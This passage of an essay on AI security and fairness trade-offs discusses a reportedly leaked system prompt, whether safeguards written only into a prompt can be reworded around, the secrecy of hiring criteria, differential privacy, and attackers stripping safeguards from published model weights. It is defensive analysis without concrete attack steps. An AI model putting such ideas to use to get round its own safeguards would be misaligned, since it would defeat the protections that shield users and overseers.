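The longer text reportedly includes about 330,000 characters describing 128 tools and 428,000 characters of instructions for 44 kinds of task, such as booking a restaurant by phone. The remaining 196,000 or so cover behaviour, memory and safety, and are about six times the length of the published prompt. If the leaked text is genuine, a reader of the official version would learn some of the model's rules but little about what it can do with its tools. Publication would also not reveal an unauthorised change,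 like the one to Grok's prompt, in any part the developer withholds.

Whether such a leak endangers users depends on how the product enforces its rules. According to the same report, commands that delete files on a user's computer fail by default, and knowing about this block does not let an attacker bypass it. The prompt also tells the model to refuse to transfer money, even with the user's permission. If that instruction were the only safeguard, an attacker who had read it could look for wording that gets around it.

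If reading a system's prompt is enough to make the system unsafe, it was already insecure. Kerckhoffs' principle allows a system to depend on a replaceable secret such as a key, but a system prompt is a poor choice of secret because the model receives it in every conversation and may repeat it. Keeping the prompt secret can still slow an attacker down, and a company may have commercial reasons to do so. The security team should give its testers the full prompt and check whether the safeguards still work.

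A secret prompt can also hide unfairness. If the hiring assistant's prompt deducts points for career breaks, applicants will not find out, and an auditor who sees only the scores may take months to notice. Publishing the criteria would expose the rule, though it would also help applicants tailor their CVs. An employer can reduce that problem by checking qualifications instead of relying on secret criteria.

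### Which conflicts better design can remove

Better tests and detectors can remove most of that conflict, because a company can stop hidden instructions without treating a dialect as suspicious. A company that enforces its limits in software can publish its system prompt with little loss of security. It can also give applicants useful explanations without releasing the numbers that make membership inference easier.

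Careful design can reduce the conflicts over logs and bias audits, but some risk will remain. Any record detailed enough to reconstruct an attack may expose someone if it leaks, and a company cannot compare groups without some information about who belongs to them. Separate storage, encryption and early deletion limit the damage from a theft but make later investigations somewhat harder.

Differential privacy unavoidably conflicts with learning about the smallest groups. If only three applicants have a certain disability, a strong privacy guarantee prevents the model from learning much that is specific to them, because anything it learned could reveal that they were in the data. Better training methods can help a group of 500 much more than a group of three.

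Researchers need a model's weights to examine it closely, but if developers publish them, attackers can use them to remove the model's safeguards. Developers cannot yet build safeguards that survive such changes, so they can control the risk only by deciding who receives the weights.
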